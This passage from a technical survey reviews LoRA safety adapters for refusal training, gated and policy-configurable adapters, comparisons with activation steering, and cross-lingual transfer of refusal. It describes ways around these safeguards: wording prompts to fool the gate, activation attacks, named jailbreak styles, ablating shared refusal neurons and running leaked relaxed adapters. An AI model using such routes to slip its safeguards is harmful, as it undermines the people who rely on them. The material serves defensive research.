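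They suggest that utility falls because ordinary text produces activations in a limited region, and a large push moves the activations outside that region, where later layers work less reliably. Equations based on this idea fit the curves closely, with R² (the share of the variation that an equation accounts for) mostly above 0.95. But the preference equation has nine adjustable parameters and the utility equation has eight, so they could fit many smooth curves, and the close fit is limited support for the explanation.

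The utility score also depends on the two prepared answers, so a model that switches to a different but equally good answer scores lower. This could matter a great deal for refusal, since there are many acceptable ways to decline.

Xu and colleagues used their analysis to design a training loss, SPLIT, that keeps both answers probable while pushing their probabilities apart. With LoRA on Qwen, SPLIT scored 1.64 out of 2 on a combined measure of concept, relevance and fluency, compared with 1.32 for ordinary supervised training. On Gemma the gain was smaller, from 1.52 to 1.64, and an existing preference method did slightly better than SPLIT. SPLIT would be awkward to use for refusal, because it would train the model to keep A⁻, a harmful answer, probable. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they largely did not explore safety-critical content.

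### A gate that sets the strength

If one g can't suit every request, the obvious remedy is to choose g for each request. *CLEAR* (2026) does this with a gate, a small network that estimates how risky a prompt is. CLEAR answers a prompt in three steps:

1. The model reads the prompt with the adapter switched off, and the gate receives averaged activations from three middle and late layers.
2. The gate turns these activations into a score g between 0 and 1.
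3. The model reads the prompt again with W + gΔW in every adapted matrix, where ΔW is the adapter's full update, and writes its answer at the same setting.

A score of 0.1 therefore adds a tenth of the safety update. All the adapted matrices share the same g. CLEAR doesn't recalculate it while the model writes, so the adapter's strength doesn't change if an answer becomes dangerous halfway through.

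The adapter has rank 8 and covers the query and value matrices of attention. Its training data came from WildJailbreak, a collection of about 260,000 plain and disguised prompts, roughly half of them harmful. The gate learned from labels marking each prompt as safe or unsafe, with extra weight on the disguised ones. A further loss pushed the scores of the two kinds apart:

$$L=\max\bigl(0,\;m-(g_{\text{unsafe}}-g_{\text{safe}})\bigr)$$

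Here m is the desired gap between the gate's scores for a harmful prompt and a harmless one. If m is 0.7 and the harmful prompt scores 0.6 while the harmless one scores 0.2, the gap is 0.4 and the loss is 0.3. Training gives more weight to the pairs that the gate separates least well. The adapter was trained only on harmful prompts with safe answers, and the gate was meant to keep it from acting on harmless prompts.

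The table compares CLEAR with full fine-tuning and with an ordinary LoRA adapter that is always on. Attack success is measured on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and the two refusal columns use XSTest's harmful and harmless prompts. GSM8K tests mathematics. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | Attack success | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | GSM8K | MMLU |
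|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none | 32.25 | 88.5 | 2.8 | 75.06 | 66.76 |
| | full | 2.00 | 94.0 | 10.8 | 66.34 | 63.86 |
| | LoRA | 0.00 | 82.5 | 6.4 | 66.72 | 64.18 |
| | CLEAR | 0.50 | 92.5 | 4.8 | 73.46 | 63.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | none | 9.50 | 48.5 | 4.8 | 46.47 | 56.68 |
| | full | 0.00 | 90.0 | 5.2 | 38.06 | 55.48 |
| | LoRA | 1.00 | 88.5 | 4.4 | 38.21 | 54.52 |
| | CLEAR | 0.00 | 96.0 | 9.6 | 41.62 | 55.40 |

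On Llama, CLEAR nearly eliminated harmful answers and lowered the mathematics score by 1.6 points, compared with 8.3 for ordinary LoRA. It also refused fewer harmless prompts than the other two methods, but XSTest has only 250 such prompts, and CLEAR refused only four fewer than LoRA.

On Gemma, over-refusal doubled to 9.6%, more than with the always-on adapter. A possible reason is that CLEAR's adapter was never trained to answer harmless prompts, so it is likely to cause a refusal whenever the gate activates it. The always-on adapter was trained on data from the same collection, and if that data included the harmless half, it learned to answer such prompts.

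The capability scores also show that the gate didn't fully close on ordinary questions. If g were 0, CLEAR would give exactly the original model's answer, but Llama's MMLU score fell by 3.1 points, slightly more than with ordinary LoRA, and Gemma's mathematics score fell by 4.9 points. Each test question came after five worked examples, a format that may not have appeared in the gate's training data.

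#### When the gate is wrong

The gate applies the safety adapter unnecessarily when it gives a harmless prompt a high score. If it gives a harmful prompt a low score, the prompt reaches something close to the original model, which for Llama gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the HarmBench requests. An attacker can therefore get around the adapter by wording a request so that the gate scores it as safe. *CLEAR* acknowledges both kinds of error and warns that unfamiliar jailbreaks might get past the gate.

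In tests on four Qwen2.5 models, the gate's AUROC for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones rose from 0.78 in the model with 0.5 billion weights to 0.96 in the one with 7 billion. The average gap between the two kinds of prompt was only 0.07 to 0.09 in the three smaller models, but 0.24 in the largest.

These gaps make it hard to attribute all of CLEAR's success to the gate. In the smallest model, attack success fell from 22.5% to 0.25% and the mathematics score rose slightly, even though the gate gave harmful and harmless prompts similar average scores. A small gap could still be effective if both averages were near zero. Averages of 0.02 and 0.11, for example, differ by a factor of more than five. Otherwise, the adapter ran at much the same strength on both kinds of prompt, and something else must explain why mathematics performance didn't suffer. Running CLEAR's own adapter with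 g fixed at its average value would show whether varying g contributed to these results.

The developers also attacked Gemma's internal activations directly, searching for small changes that would make it comply. The attacks succeeded between 0% and 18.4% of the time against CLEAR, depending on the layer, and between 31% and 54% of the time against ordinary LoRA. This experiment did not test gating alone, because CLEAR's defence also used the gate's score to pull suspicious activations back towards those of harmless prompts.

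The gate takes little storage. For Gemma it has about 664,000 weights, whereas the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion. Running the gate requires a second pass through the prompt. Developers also lose the convenience of merging the LoRA adapter into the model, because CLEAR changes the adapter's strength from prompt to prompt.

Disentangled Safety Adapters, which Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2025, separate safety from the model more completely than CLEAR does. Their safety modules take the frozen model's activations as input without changing how the model computes them. A CLEAR adapter works inside the attention layers, so once its gate opens, it alters the activations that all later layers use.

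### Choosing which policies apply

A developer may want to adjust which safety policies apply, as well as how strongly. A service for adults and a service for schools might need different rules on sexual content but the same rules on violence. Training one adapter for every combination soon becomes impractical, since eight policies that can each be on or off give 256 combinations.

*Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) avoids this by training a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork takes written policies and produces an adapter for the chosen set. A frozen text model first turns each policy into a vector. Attention layers then combine only the vectors of the policies that are switched on, and a final network converts the result into A and B for seven matrices. Every layer of the language model uses the same seven pairs.

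Pathmanathan and Huang collected the model's own answers to harmful requests with and without the relevant policy in the prompt. They then trained the hypernetwork, using supervised learning followed by DPO, to reproduce each kind of answer from the policy settings alone. They tested it on two of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

With every policy on, Llama Guard classified 97.6% of the 7B model's answers as safe, compared with 80.0% for the original model and 93.6% when the policies were in the prompt. Compliance2LoRA generates an adapter instead of including the policies in the prompt, which reduced the tokens per request from about 2,080 to about 580.

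#### Switching a policy off

Turning a policy off generally made the model reason about it less and give fewer safe answers in that category. In some categories, such as violence, the answers stayed safe. With the policy on sexual content off, the model's reasoning referred to that policy less often, but the model still didn't produce unsafe answers. Pathmanathan and Huang attribute this to the original model, which had already learned to refuse such requests. Those refusals are in the frozen weights, so removing a policy from the adapter doesn't remove them.

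That explanation may be incomplete. In a test after only the supervised stage, 90.9% of the 7B model's answers were still safe with the policy relevant to each request switched off, compared with 80.0% overall for the original model. The remaining policies had apparently made the model more cautious about the category that was off. The later DPO stage may have reduced this effect, because it trained the model to distinguish more sharply between a policy being on and off.

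Another experiment switched off two policies at a time, although the training data contained no examples made for these pairs. A judge model counted how often the 7B model's reasoning referred to each policy. With the misinformation and privacy policies off, references to them fell by 77% and 52% respectively, and references to the sexual content policy, which was still on, hardly changed. With the privacy and sexual content policies off, references to them fell by 54% and 31%, but references to the misinformation policy apparently rose by 34%.

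Such side effects also occur without generated adapters. When Pathmanathan and Huang put the policies in the prompt instead and removed the same pair, references to misinformation fell by 36%. Separately trained models also changed in categories that should have stayed the same. However, these counts describe the model's reasoning, and safe answers persisted without it, so reasoning can change without behaviour changing.

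#### Relaxing refusal in one field

A provider may also want to switch off refusals for particular users. A vaccine researcher, for example, can have legitimate questions about a virus that a public chatbot should refuse to answer. *PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses adapters that relax refusal in a single field. In the intended setup, the provider checks the user's credentials and keeps the adapter on its own servers.

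The table shows the percentage of expert questions about chemical, biological and computer security that Llama-3.1-8B refused, and the percentage of general harmful requests it refused.

| Field allowed | Chemical | Biological | Computer | General harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 96.4 | 93.3 | 98.0 | 99.3 |
| chemical | 7.2 | 75.2 | 98.7 | 97.7 |
| biological | 87.7 | 10.1 | 97.5 | 95.4 |
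| computer | 93.5 | 85.4 | 2.9 | 85.2 |

Each adapter removed most refusals in its own field, and average capability fell by at most 1.2 points. Some adapters also reduced refusals outside their fields. The chemistry adapter lowered the refusal rate in biology by 18 points, perhaps because the two subjects overlap. The computer security adapter lowered the refusal rate for general harmful requests, which cover violence, hate, disinformation, sexual content and illegal acts, by about 14 points. This second drop is harder to explain by overlap between subjects.

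The credential check protects only the provider's own service. Anyone who obtained both the adapter file and the open model could run the relaxed version without a check.

### Adding adapters together

A user with permission in two fields would need two adapters at once. The simplest way to combine them is to add their updates, which gives

$$Wx + B_1A_1x + B_2A_2x$$

leaving out the scaling constants. The result is the same as a single adapter with the rows of A₁ and A₂ stacked and the columns of B₁ and B₂ side by side, so its rank is at most the sum of the two ranks.

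Both adapters receive every input, and nothing in the formula keeps one inactive on inputs meant for the other. Suppose privacy requests are represented by the vector (2, 0) and misinformation requests by (1, 2), and each adapter takes the dot product of the input with its own direction. A privacy adapter with direction (1, 0) computes 2 on privacy requests and 1 on misinformation requests, so it acts at half strength on the latter. A misinformation adapter with direction (0, 1) computes 2 on misinformation requests and 0 on privacy requests, so it does not interfere with the privacy adapter in return.

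In this example the privacy adapter could avoid the problem by reading (2, −1), which is at right angles to (1, 2). Real requests on one subject vary along many directions, some of which they share with other subjects. An adapter has only r read directions, which may not be enough to detect every request on one subject while ignoring every request on another.

Tan and colleagues argue that adding adapters works if each one's contribution is close to zero outside its field. Their single-field results suggest this holds only approximately. The chemical and computer adapters reduced refusals in biology by 18 and 8 points, respectively. Adding both might reduce them by more or less than 26 points, because refusals aren't proportional to the size of the update.

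Adapters can also interact across layers. The first adapter's changes in an early layer affect the second adapter's input in later layers, so the second may receive inputs that never occur when it is used alone. Adapters judged safe individually can therefore be unsafe together. Compliance2LoRA avoids adding adapters together by generating one adapter for the whole set of policies, but that adapter can still change behaviour covered by other policies, as the misinformation result shows.

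### How adapters compare with activation steering

Activation steering also lets a developer adjust behaviour while the model runs. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. Most of the methods were forms of activation steering. The others were LoRA, full fine-tuning and two ways of describing the desired behaviour in the prompt.

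The target behaviours were 500 concepts taken from the labels of SAE features. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair expressing the concept and the other not. Most methods were trained on all 500 concepts, but full fine-tuning was limited to 20 because of its cost. GPT-4o-mini then scored new answers from 0 to 2 for how clearly they expressed the concept.

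Yang and colleagues also measured side effects on relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, exact instruction-following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, harmful answers and false refusals. They divided each change by the full range of its test and averaged the eleven results. A score of 0.10 means that the tests worsened by an average of a tenth of their range.

#### Effect and side effects

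On both models, any steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than a prompt written by a language model also had larger side effects on average. A-PSR, one of the strongest steering methods, adjusts its strength at every token. It raised the concept score by 1.20 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12 respectively.

Stronger control usually did more damage, as Xu and colleagues also found. Some weak interventions improved unrelated scores, and reversing their direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that concepts are entangled, since a general disturbance would do similar harm in both directions.

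Trained interventions generally had a better balance than directions calculated from average activations. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that training matters more than whether the intervention is a vector or an adapter. On Gemma, a calculated vector had a combined score of 1.06 out of 2, while supervised training gave 1.45 for a vector and 1.52 for LoRA. With SPLIT, both reached about 1.64. On Qwen, the vector trained with supervision scored higher than the adapter, 1.58 to 1.32.

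Yang and colleagues repeated the training with only 6, 12, 36 or 72 of the 144 answers for each concept. LoRA, A-PSR and two other learned methods needed more examples to approach their full effect than DiffMean, which subtracts average activations. But DiffMean's full effect was also smaller, at 0.31 points in English on the smaller model, compared with 1.08 for LoRA.

#### The cross-lingual test

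Yang and colleagues then gave the models matching instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They chose each method's strength from its results in English and kept it fixed. The main score combined concept C, relevance I and fluency F for each answer:

$$O=\frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F}$$

or zero if any of the three was zero. An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5, and a fluent, relevant answer that doesn't express the concept gets 0. Retention is the average improvement in O in the other four languages divided by the improvement in English. Both are measured against the original model in the same language, so a model that is weaker in Korean to begin with doesn't count against the method.

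The table shows results for eight of the methods on the 2B model. Concept gains and relevance losses are in points on the 0 to 2 scales. ReFT-r1 and LoReFT are learned changes to activations, and FLAS generates its changes to activations with a network trained on many concepts.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Retention |
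|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 1.09 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

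LoRA kept 92% of its improvement, about the same as A-PSR and more than the other steering methods. Its concepts transferred fully to the other languages. It lost the rest mainly because its answers addressed the instruction less well, and slightly because they were less fluent. DiffMean had the same problem more severely, with its fluency loss rising from 0.26 to 0.58. For 11 of the 13 methods that Yang and colleagues list, answers lost more relevance outside English.

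LoRA's effect varies with the input, while DiffMean adds the same vector everywhere. This difference alone doesn't explain LoRA's result, because FLAS also responds to the input and had the lowest retention. The comparison with full fine-tuning is also uncertain, because that row covers only 13 concepts and the others cover 50.

These results don't show how well a refusal adapter would work, because the targets were general concepts and changes in refusal were measured as side effects. The written prompt also got its strong results on ordinary instructions, where no user was trying to make the model ignore it.

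#### Why stronger steering does damage

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, give a more specific account of the side effects for one kind of steering. Attention compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and tokens with higher scores have more influence. If steering adds λr to the query, the difference between the scores of tokens j and l changes by

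$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d}}\; r\cdot(k_j-k_l)$$

where the k's are the keys and d is their length. Only differences matter, because raising every score equally leaves the attention unchanged.

Suppose the model divides its attention between a token it needs and an irrelevant one. If the needed token's score is higher by 2, it gets 88% of the attention. If each unit of λ reduces that gap by 1, the needed token's share falls to 73% at λ = 1, 50% at λ = 2 and 27% at λ = 3. The model can then fail to use a number or name in the prompt, even though steering was meant to change only its tone.

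Luo and colleagues found that attention is usually concentrated on a few tokens. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of it. Stronger steering more often moved attention away from these tokens. Preventing nearly all changes in attention restored the model's other abilities but largely removed the steering effect. Their method, SKOP, removes only the parts of the steering vector that move attention from important tokens to unimportant ones. They report that it reduces the loss of ability to between a seventh and a fifth of its original size while keeping over 95% of the steering effect.

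An adapter on the query matrix, such as CLEAR's, could do the same kind of damage, because it adds gBAx to the query and a larger g moves attention further. But training can make BAx small for inputs where moving attention would make the answer worse, which isn't possible with a fixed vector. Luo and colleagues studied only steering vectors, so a useful next test would be to track attention as g changes in a refusal adapter.

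### Limits peculiar to adapters

Adapters and steering vectors both involve a trade-off between strength and usefulness, and both need a way to recognise harmful requests before a gate can respond to them. A developer can also merge either one into the model, adding a fixed steering vector as a constant.

An adapter's effect is harder to predict than a fixed vector's because it depends on the input. Two vectors added at the same layer act as a single vector, their sum, but how two adapters combine varies with the input. When an adapter modifies many matrices, its changes to the earlier ones also affect the input to the later ones, which produces the g² term. This doesn't happen with a vector added at only one layer.

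An adjustable adapter needs more testing than a fixed one. A developer who offers five strengths and three optional adapters has 5 × 2³ = 40 settings, including those with every optional adapter off. Each setting needs its own checks for harmful answers, over-refusal and capability, because tests at one setting don't establish that the others are safe. A gate with a continuous score has no finite list of settings, so the developer has to test the range of strengths that real prompts produce.

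## Whether trained refusal carries over to unseen requests, languages and tasks

However many settings a developer tests, users will send requests that the test set doesn't contain. Suppose an adapter learned to refuse from English requests for help with burglary, phishing and similar crimes. Later requests can differ from these in several ways:

- **Wording.** Someone asks for the same help in different words.
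- **Kind of harm.** The request is about forging prescriptions, and the training set had nothing on medicine.
- **Form of attack.** The request hides the question inside a story or a role-play.
- **Language.** The same question arrives in Swahili.
- **Task.** The model controls an email account, and the user tells it to send the phishing message instead of describing one.

Refusal can also extend to harmless requests, such as one from a homeowner who has locked herself out. Success on one of these tests doesn't imply success on another, and many experiments change several things at once.

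### When the read direction misses

If a rank-1 adapter's Ax is 3 on harmful English prompts like those in training, but 0.2 on a translation of one of them, the adapter adds 3B to the matrix's output for the English prompt and 0.2B for the translation, one-fifteenth as much.

The effect on behaviour depends on how close the model already was to refusing. Suppose the log-odds of refusal start at −3 and each unit of Ax raises them by 2. They then rise to +3 for the English prompt, a 95% chance of refusal, but only to −2.6 for the translated one, a 7% chance. If the log-odds for the translated prompt had started at −0.3, the same increase of 0.4 would have raised them to +0.1, making the model more likely than not to open with a refusal. Refusal can therefore seem to transfer well to a language in which the original model already almost refused.

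A real adapter covers many matrices, each with its own A. Early layers process the words of a particular language, while later ones may represent an English request and its translation by similar vectors. Ax for the translation could then be 0.2 in layer 3 and 2.8 in layer 20, which would restore the refusal. The frozen layers could also restore it by amplifying a small push. But the model might still not refuse if the frozen layers that turn a push into a refusal in English don't do so in Swahili.

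Research on refusal directions suggests that, in an adapter trained in English, B may produce refusals in many languages while A fails to pick out the harmful requests. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a refusal direction from any language with good safety training also worked in other languages, but the models often separated harmful prompts from harmless ones poorly outside English. The paper's own tests, on languages such as Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, found that directions from languages with at least partial safety training transferred broadly. Directions from languages in which the model was very unsafe did not reliably change refusals in any language.

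Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, looked for the frozen parts of the model that produce refusal in several languages. They found MLP neurons that contributed to refusals and linked those in neighbouring layers that were active together or affected one another. Some links were the same in English and another language. Replacing the activations in these shared links with their averages on harmless text raised attack success on non-English AdvBench requests from 32.5% to 91.7% in Qwen3-8B and from 31.4% to 52.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-8B, doing the same to a random set of equal size left attack success at 32.3%.

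Refusal in different languages therefore seems to depend on some of the same neurons. Disabling all the links found for each language, including the shared ones, did less damage to Qwen (82.7%) than disabling the shared ones alone. The effects evidently aren't additive, so the size of the increase is a poor guide to how much of refusal depends on the shared links.

### New wording and new kinds of harm

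Small changes of wording matter even for models that their developers have safety-trained. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, replaced the harmful words in each request with labelled slots, such as one for an illegal substance. They then translated each template and filled its slots in several ways. Between 60 and 100% of all unsafe answers came from templates that succeeded as attacks with some fillings but not others. Trying only one filling missed about half of the templates that could succeed, so a developer who tests one wording of each request will overlook many weaknesses.

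There is little evidence on whether trained refusal carries over to new kinds of harm. Wang, Ma and colleagues found plain LoRA slightly less safe than full fine-tuning on the HEx-PHI instructions, but those instructions may involve the same kinds of harm as the training conversations. Pathmanathan and Huang's adapters often remained cautious in a category whose policy was switched off, although the original model's refusals contributed to that. A direct test would train an adapter on all categories but one, test it on the omitted category, and repeat this for each category.

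### New attacks in three rounds

Developers often look for new attacks, train the model against them, and repeat. Mou and colleagues imitated this cycle with LoRA. They divided the 15 types of jailbreak in their training data into three groups and added one group per round, using supervised refusals. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded after each round. The last column comes from their main experiment, which used all 15 types together.

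| Model and test | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, WildJailbreak | 40.05 | 32.55 | 21.70 | 14.55 | 7.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SG-Bench | 36.63 | 25.03 | 5.06 | 1.69 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SALAD-Bench | 34.46 | 22.20 | 7.70 | 3.20 | 1.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildJailbreak | 18.30 | 10.80 | 5.75 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SG-Bench | 10.82 | 4.18 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
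| Llama-3.1-8B, SALAD-Bench | 24.62 | 10.72 | 3.02 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

Both models became safer in every round, and their other abilities changed little. Qwen's mathematics score, for example, fell from 71.2 to 70.2. But each round added both more training and new attack types, so the results don't show that the variety of attacks caused the improvement. A control experiment could instead add more examples of the same five types in each round.

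The choice of attacks probably did matter in round 2, when the success rate of attacks on Qwen in SG-Bench fell from 25% to 5%. Mou and colleagues also ran full fine-tuning with DPO on the same three groups, which produced almost the same drop, from 28.6% to 4.6%. Since two very different training methods gave such similar results, the drop probably came from the data. The second group may have contained attacks similar to those in SG-Bench.

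Attack success was roughly two to three times as high after training in rounds as after training on everything at once. Later rounds may have partly undone earlier ones, much as LoRA forgot earlier tasks when Shuttleworth and colleagues merged one adapter after another. Alternatively, the two schedules may have given each example a different amount of training.

After the three rounds, attacks succeeded less often against the LoRA models than against the fully fine-tuned ones, whose attack success rates on WildJailbreak were 21.35% for Qwen and 8.65% for Llama. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of low rank, because LoRA used supervised refusals and full fine-tuning used DPO. When Mou and colleagues used supervised refusals for both, full fine-tuning had the lower attack success rate, but it also made the models refuse many harmless instructions.

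#### How new the test attacks were

Mou and colleagues call the test attacks unseen, but they don't measure how much these overlap with the training attacks. The training attacks come from SafeEdit, which contains 48 types from online sources, 15 of them in its training split. SG-Bench uses six techniques, including prefix injection (telling the model how to begin its answer), forbidding common refusal phrases, and a role-play prompt called AIM. These attacks are so well known that they could easily be among the 15 in SafeEdit's training split.

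WildJailbreak's prompts are synthetic but draw on real conversations with chatbots, so they may be less like the training attacks. Both models ended with their highest attack success on WildJailbreak, which is consistent with this. The other 33 attack types in SafeEdit would be a cleaner test because they don't appear in SafeEdit's training split. But those attacks are also fixed, as Mou and colleagues acknowledge, whereas a real attacker can try something else after each refusal.

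WildJailbreak also contains harmless prompts worded like attacks. Mou and colleagues don't report how often the models refused these, so the adapters may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. That would lower the attack success rate, but the model would also refuse a novelist who asks it to play a villain.

### Classifying unsafe prompts

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, an October 2026 preprint, provides the most careful comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning on unfamiliar prompts. It trained models to label prompts as safe or unsafe, so it is evidence about how well recognition of harm transfers, not refusal. To refuse, a chat model has to recognise the harm and also answer differently because of it. Lee and colleagues found that base models can recognise harmful requests without refusing them.

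The study used two models with 400 million weights each and the same pre-training data. One was an encoder, which can use the whole prompt when processing each word, and the other was a decoder, which processes text from left to right as chat models do. Both were trained on 29,095 prompts from the Aegis 2.0 collection, using rank-16 LoRA adapters. The encoder classified prompts through a new classification layer. Versions of the decoder either used such a layer too, wrote the classification as a word, or wrote the word followed by a one-sentence reason. The researchers trained most versions with 15 random seeds, but used nine for those that wrote reasons.

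The table gives averages over seeds, in per cent. Accuracy is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts, so guessing scores 50. The last two columns show the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts from OR-Bench that the classifier flagged as unsafe.

| Version | Aegis accuracy, LoRA | Aegis accuracy, full | WildJailbreak accuracy, LoRA | WildJailbreak accuracy, full | Harmless flagged, LoRA | Harmless flagged, full |
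|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, layer | 82.6 | 84.6 | 63.8 | 69.6 | 37.9 | 27.1 |
| Decoder, layer | 78.0 | 80.8 | 54.5 | 56.5 | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| Decoder, word | 78.7 | 81.3 | 55.7 | 57.7 | 66.0 | 45.7 |
| Decoder, word and reason | 82.7 | 82.6 | 69.0 | 68.7 | 29.1 | 34.2 |

For comparison, the researchers asked an ordinary chat model with 8 billion weights, given no further training, to label the same prompts. It scored 76.8% on Aegis, lower than every trained classifier, but 77.7% on WildJailbreak, 8 to 23 points higher than the classifiers. It flagged only 2.6% of the harmless prompts.

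The researchers set the threshold of each classifier with a new layer so that it caught as many unsafe prompts as the chat model. These classifiers still flagged 11 to 33 times as many harmless OR-Bench prompts as the chat model did, so a stricter threshold wouldn't have closed the gap. Typing the prompts in capital letters also lowered the trained models' accuracy by 8 to 23 points.

The two decoder versions that wrote their verdict as a word, with or without a reason, were also at a disadvantage on WildJailbreak because they read only the first 128 tokens of each prompt, and 81% of the disguised harmful prompts were longer. This limit doesn't affect the comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning within each version.

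Full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 points on Aegis in the three versions without reasons. On WildJailbreak, it led by 2 points for the decoder and nearly 6 for the encoder. But these runs used the preset learning rates, which suited LoRA badly. After the researchers tuned the rate for both methods, the encoder scored 84.45% on Aegis with LoRA and 84.07% with full fine-tuning. The learning rate might also explain LoRA's weaker results on unfamiliar prompts.

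#### Differences between seeds

At the preset rates, the standard deviation of the encoder's accuracy on Aegis across seeds was 2.0 points with LoRA, which tuning reduced to 0.65, and 0.4 points with full fine-tuning. The share of harmless prompts flagged varied far more, with a standard deviation of 13 to 18 points in some versions. If each method has a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between single runs of the two methods has a standard deviation of about 21 points. Several refusal experiments run each method only once, which can easily put the wrong method ahead on over-refusal.

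#### What the reasons contributed

Adding reasons to the training data helped the LoRA decoder on every test. The model writes the reason after the verdict, so the reason can affect that verdict only through training. The gain on Aegis disappeared when a fixed sentence replaced the reasons, but 60% of the gain remained when the reasons came from other prompts with the same label. Part of the original gain may reflect LoRA's learning rate, since halving the rate improved the version without reasons by 1.7 points.

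This result may also hold for refusal training, because the DirectRefusal set that Xue and Mirzasoleiman used attaches the same thought to every harmful request, much like the fixed sentence. If it does, answers that explain what is wrong with each request should transfer better than a fixed refusal. A developer could test this by training two adapters on the same requests, one with each kind of answer.

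### New languages

Neuwinger and colleagues trained several open models on harmful and harmless requests in 44 languages, mixed with general instructions. They used supervised training followed by DPO. They then tested the models on translated HarmBench requests, including translations into 16 languages that the safety data didn't cover. The table shows the average attack success rate as a percentage.

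| Model | Trained languages, before | Trained languages, after | Other languages, before | Other languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 2.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3 | 2.8 | 15.1 | 3.3 |

Refusal transferred almost completely on average, but not in every language. For Apertus, attack success fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa. In the other 14 languages without safety data, attack success averaged 1.4% after training.

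Some of those languages are very close to a trained one, as Bosnian is to Croatian. This similarity doesn't explain the whole pattern, because Basque and Georgian have no relatives among the trained languages, and attack success in both fell from 13.7% to under 2%. Refusal improved little in Zulu, even though the training data included a related language, Swahili. Apertus learned to refuse in Amharic and Yoruba when the training data included them, and attack success fell from 31.8% in Amharic and 26.7% in Yoruba to below 1.5% in both. Adding Zulu examples might do the same for Zulu.

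Training made Olmo less safe in Amharic, where attack success rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. This is likely because the original model wrote too little coherent Amharic to give harmful answers, and training improved its Amharic. A low rate of harmful answers doesn't show that a model is safe in a language it barely knows.

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) studied whether refusals trained in one language carry over to others, using RefusEU, a dataset of refusals in 12 European languages. Neuwinger and colleagues summarise the finding as uneven transfer from English. They also tested a public version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with RefusEU on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts. Attack success in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, three non-European languages, was 0.0%, compared with 4.3% for the original model. They don't report an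 over-refusal rate for the trained model, so it may simply refuse too many harmless requests.

Miao and colleagues found that ordinary supervised safety training lowered attack success in some languages but not in others. On MultiJail, the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 20.3% to 9.8% in Chinese and from 52.4% to 31.4% in Korean, but rose slightly in Swahili, from 37.8% to 39.4%.

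Their method uses English as an anchor and updates less than 1% of the weights, chosen from the pathways they found. On Gemma-2-9B, it reduced the average attack success rate across five languages from 12.3% to 2.3%, while supervised training reduced it only to 11.2%. A small update can therefore improve safety in several languages if it changes the right weights. A low-rank update might not do the same, because LoRA restricts the directions in which each matrix can change instead of selecting individual weights.

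None of these experiments compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same refusals, so how low rank affects the transfer of refusal between languages remains unknown. In Yang and colleagues' steering evaluation, LoRA kept more of its effect in other languages than full fine-tuning did, but the targets were general concepts rather than refusal.

### Refusals of harmless requests

An adapter that refuses a wider range of harmful requests can also refuse a larger number of harmless ones. If Ax is high for anything phrased like a request for a dangerous recipe, it will also be high for some requests for ordinary recipes. Neuwinger and colleagues tested this by filling the slots in their harmful templates with harmless words.

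Supervised training raised Olmo's refusal rate for requests labelled harmless from 2.7% to 28.4% outside English, while the rate in English stayed at 10.3%. Llama's rate outside English rose from 4.5% to 14.1%. A developer who checked over-refusal only in English would have missed both increases. DPO then lowered the rates outside English to 19.8% for Olmo and 5.3% for Llama. About 91% of the DPO pairs concerned harmless requests, so the improvement may come more from the data than from the method. Some of the refusals may also have been reasonable, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels.

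Learning to answer harmless requests doesn't always transfer either. After both stages, Llama refused the template-based harmless requests about as often as the original model did, but its refusal rate on OR-Bench rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. Part of this rise may be justified, because Neuwinger and colleagues' judge classified about 20% of OR-Bench's prompts as harmful. The same data had the opposite effect on Apertus, whose refusal rate on OR-Bench fell from 82.6% to 34.6%.

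### From words to actions

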